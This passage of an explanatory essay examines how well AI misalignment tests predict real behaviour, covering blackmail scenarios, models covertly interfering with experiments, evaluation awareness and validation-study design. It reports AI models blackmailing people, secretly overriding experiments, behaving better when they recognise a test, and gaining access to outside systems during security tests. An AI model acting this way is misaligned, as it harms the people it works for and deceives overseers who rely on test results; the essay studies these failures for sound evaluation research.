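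Lynch and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as a ranking. They found the scenarios by searching for failures and adjusting the details until some model misbehaved, so a low rate may only mean that nobody found a version in which that model misbehaves. The samples are also small. For Opus 4.6, 13 of 20 runs gives a 95% interval of 43% to 82%, while the interval for Opus 4.7 is 3% to 30%. The intervals don't overlap, so the two models probably do differ in this exact scenario. This doesn't show that they differ in general, and Opus 4.7 has the most runs in the last column.

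Whether the blackmail test failed to predict the new results depends on which rule is in question. The results don't bear on the rule "do not threaten people to get your way", because a model can follow it and still stop an experiment it thinks is wrong. If the rule is "do not override the people you work for", the blackmail test covered one dramatic way of breaking it and gave little evidence about the others. Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains something close to this second rule. Under it, the model should raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own, and being open about an unauthorised action does not make it authorised.

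The second reading seems more useful, because Anthropic calls both sets of tests "agentic misalignment", and a reader who sees a perfect score under that name will expect more than an absence of blackmail. Still, the comparison is not a prediction study. Nobody chose the new scenarios beforehand as the outcome to predict, and they are simulations rather than real use. Also, a test on which all the models score the same can't predict which of them will interfere most.

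### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike a robot policy, can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so its score may not predict how it behaves with users.

Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of situations as tests, and breaks a rule at rate $v_1$ when it does and $v_0$ when it doesn't. Its overall rate is

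$$v=a\,v_1+(1-a)\,v_0$$

A model might violate the constraint in none of the situations it classifies as tests ($v_1 = 0$) and in 7% of those it classifies as real use ($v_0 = 7\%$). If it correctly classifies 99% of test scenarios, its violation rate in the test is 0.07%, and 20 runs will almost certainly show no violations. If it also misclassifies 5% of real situations as tests, its violation rate in use is 6.65%, which is 95 times as high.

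The recognition rates in this example are close to measured rates. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also checked how often the model, in its reasoning while it worked, mentioned an alignment test or grading and oversight.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
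|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The top row shows how well the model can tell a test from real use when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question. It also shows how little most tests resemble real use, and how much closer the replayed conversations come. It doesn't show that the model makes this distinction unprompted or acts on it.

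Test awareness has also made Anthropic distrust some of its own results. The developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 4.5. The company withheld full results from an expanded set of blackmail and similar scenarios because the model often said that it was in a test and the results might not reflect real behaviour. Haiku 4.5 is also the first model in the run of perfect scores, which come from scenarios closely related to those.

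Later models have not made this easier. The testing organisation Apollo Research found no serious misconduct in Opus 4.6, but the model talked so much about being tested that Apollo doubted how much its tests could show, according to a passage from the system card quoted by Ivanov. Anthropic reports significantly more of this talk in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

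The easiest way to estimate how much awareness of being tested changes what models do is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Lynch and colleagues did this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which, unlike the Claude models, sometimes secretly interfered with the experiment. It interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it suspected a test and in 4 of the other 8. There are too few runs to show a difference, and the two groups may differ in other ways, since whatever made the model suspicious could also have affected its choice.

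Researchers can instead change the situation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* takes two versions of a request that mean the same but look more or less like a test, and measures the difference in a safety score $S$. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls this the safety validity gap:

$$\text{SVG}=|S_{c_1}-S_{c_2}|$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two versions. Harmless requests serve as a control, because the gap between their versions should be close to zero. The comparison is weakest in how it matches the versions, since a request that a user presents as hypothetical may deserve a different answer from a real one, whether or not the model treats it as a possible test.

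Another method is to edit the model's written reasoning, adding or removing the thought that this is a test, and let the model continue from there. The results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that such thoughts had little effect on how open models behaved on benchmarks, and an earlier study in which such thoughts reduced covert misconduct. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how safety tests work. Those models scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so a tester who only reads the reasoning could miss the effect.

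Researchers can also suppress the internal activity that represents being in a test. Lynch and colleagues report that doing this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its rate on the old blackmail scenario from 0% to about 7%, the figure used in the example above. However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the suppressed activity may overlap with whatever makes the model refuse harmful actions. Suppressing it could then cause misconduct directly, even in a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. The result is a reason to doubt the 0% rate, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in real use.

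None of these methods replaces observing how the agent behaves in use. OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The disagreement is about how large the effect is, in which models and on which tests.

### A record that could validate a benchmark

No published study seems to have related scores on a constraint-learning benchmark to violations in later use. The material for one would be a table with a row for each agent and these columns:

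1. Its benchmark results, including violations, task success and refusals of permitted actions, with the number of runs.
2. The forecast, with its date.
3. The hours of use and the number of occasions on which the agent could have broken the limit.
4. Each violation, with its severity and the conditions at the time.
5. Each time a person or a safety system stopped the agent, and every change to its software.

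In use, as in a benchmark, a count of violations means little without the number of occasions on which the agent could have broken the rule. The safety system's interventions also matter, because a good system stops attempts before they become violations. If a guard stops a robot ten times at the edge of the forbidden zone, the count of violations is zero, but the benchmark should have predicted ten attempts.

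Such a study would need more agents than most robotics papers have. With 100 agents and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from 0.46 to 0.71. The agents should come from different training methods, and some should have bad scores, because including only agents that passed would narrow the range of scores. A warehouse wouldn't let agents with bad scores operate near its staff, but a researcher could test them in an empty hall with tape marking the forbidden zone.

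The record of behaviour in use should include incidents that no test had a category for. Anthropic found that it had not anticipated, in its pre-release checks, several cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. It calls building representative tests an open research problem. Partly because of such incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in internal use that earlier tests had missed. The company built new tests from those failures and reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. A validation study is meant to test for this kind of link, but OpenAI introduced other safeguards at about the same time and gives no figures to separate their effects.

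To help show which rule an agent has learned, the record needs another column marking when the intended rule and its main rivals required different behaviour. For example, in a warehouse with a barrier at the edge of the forbidden zone, the column would mark the days when the barrier was away for repairs.
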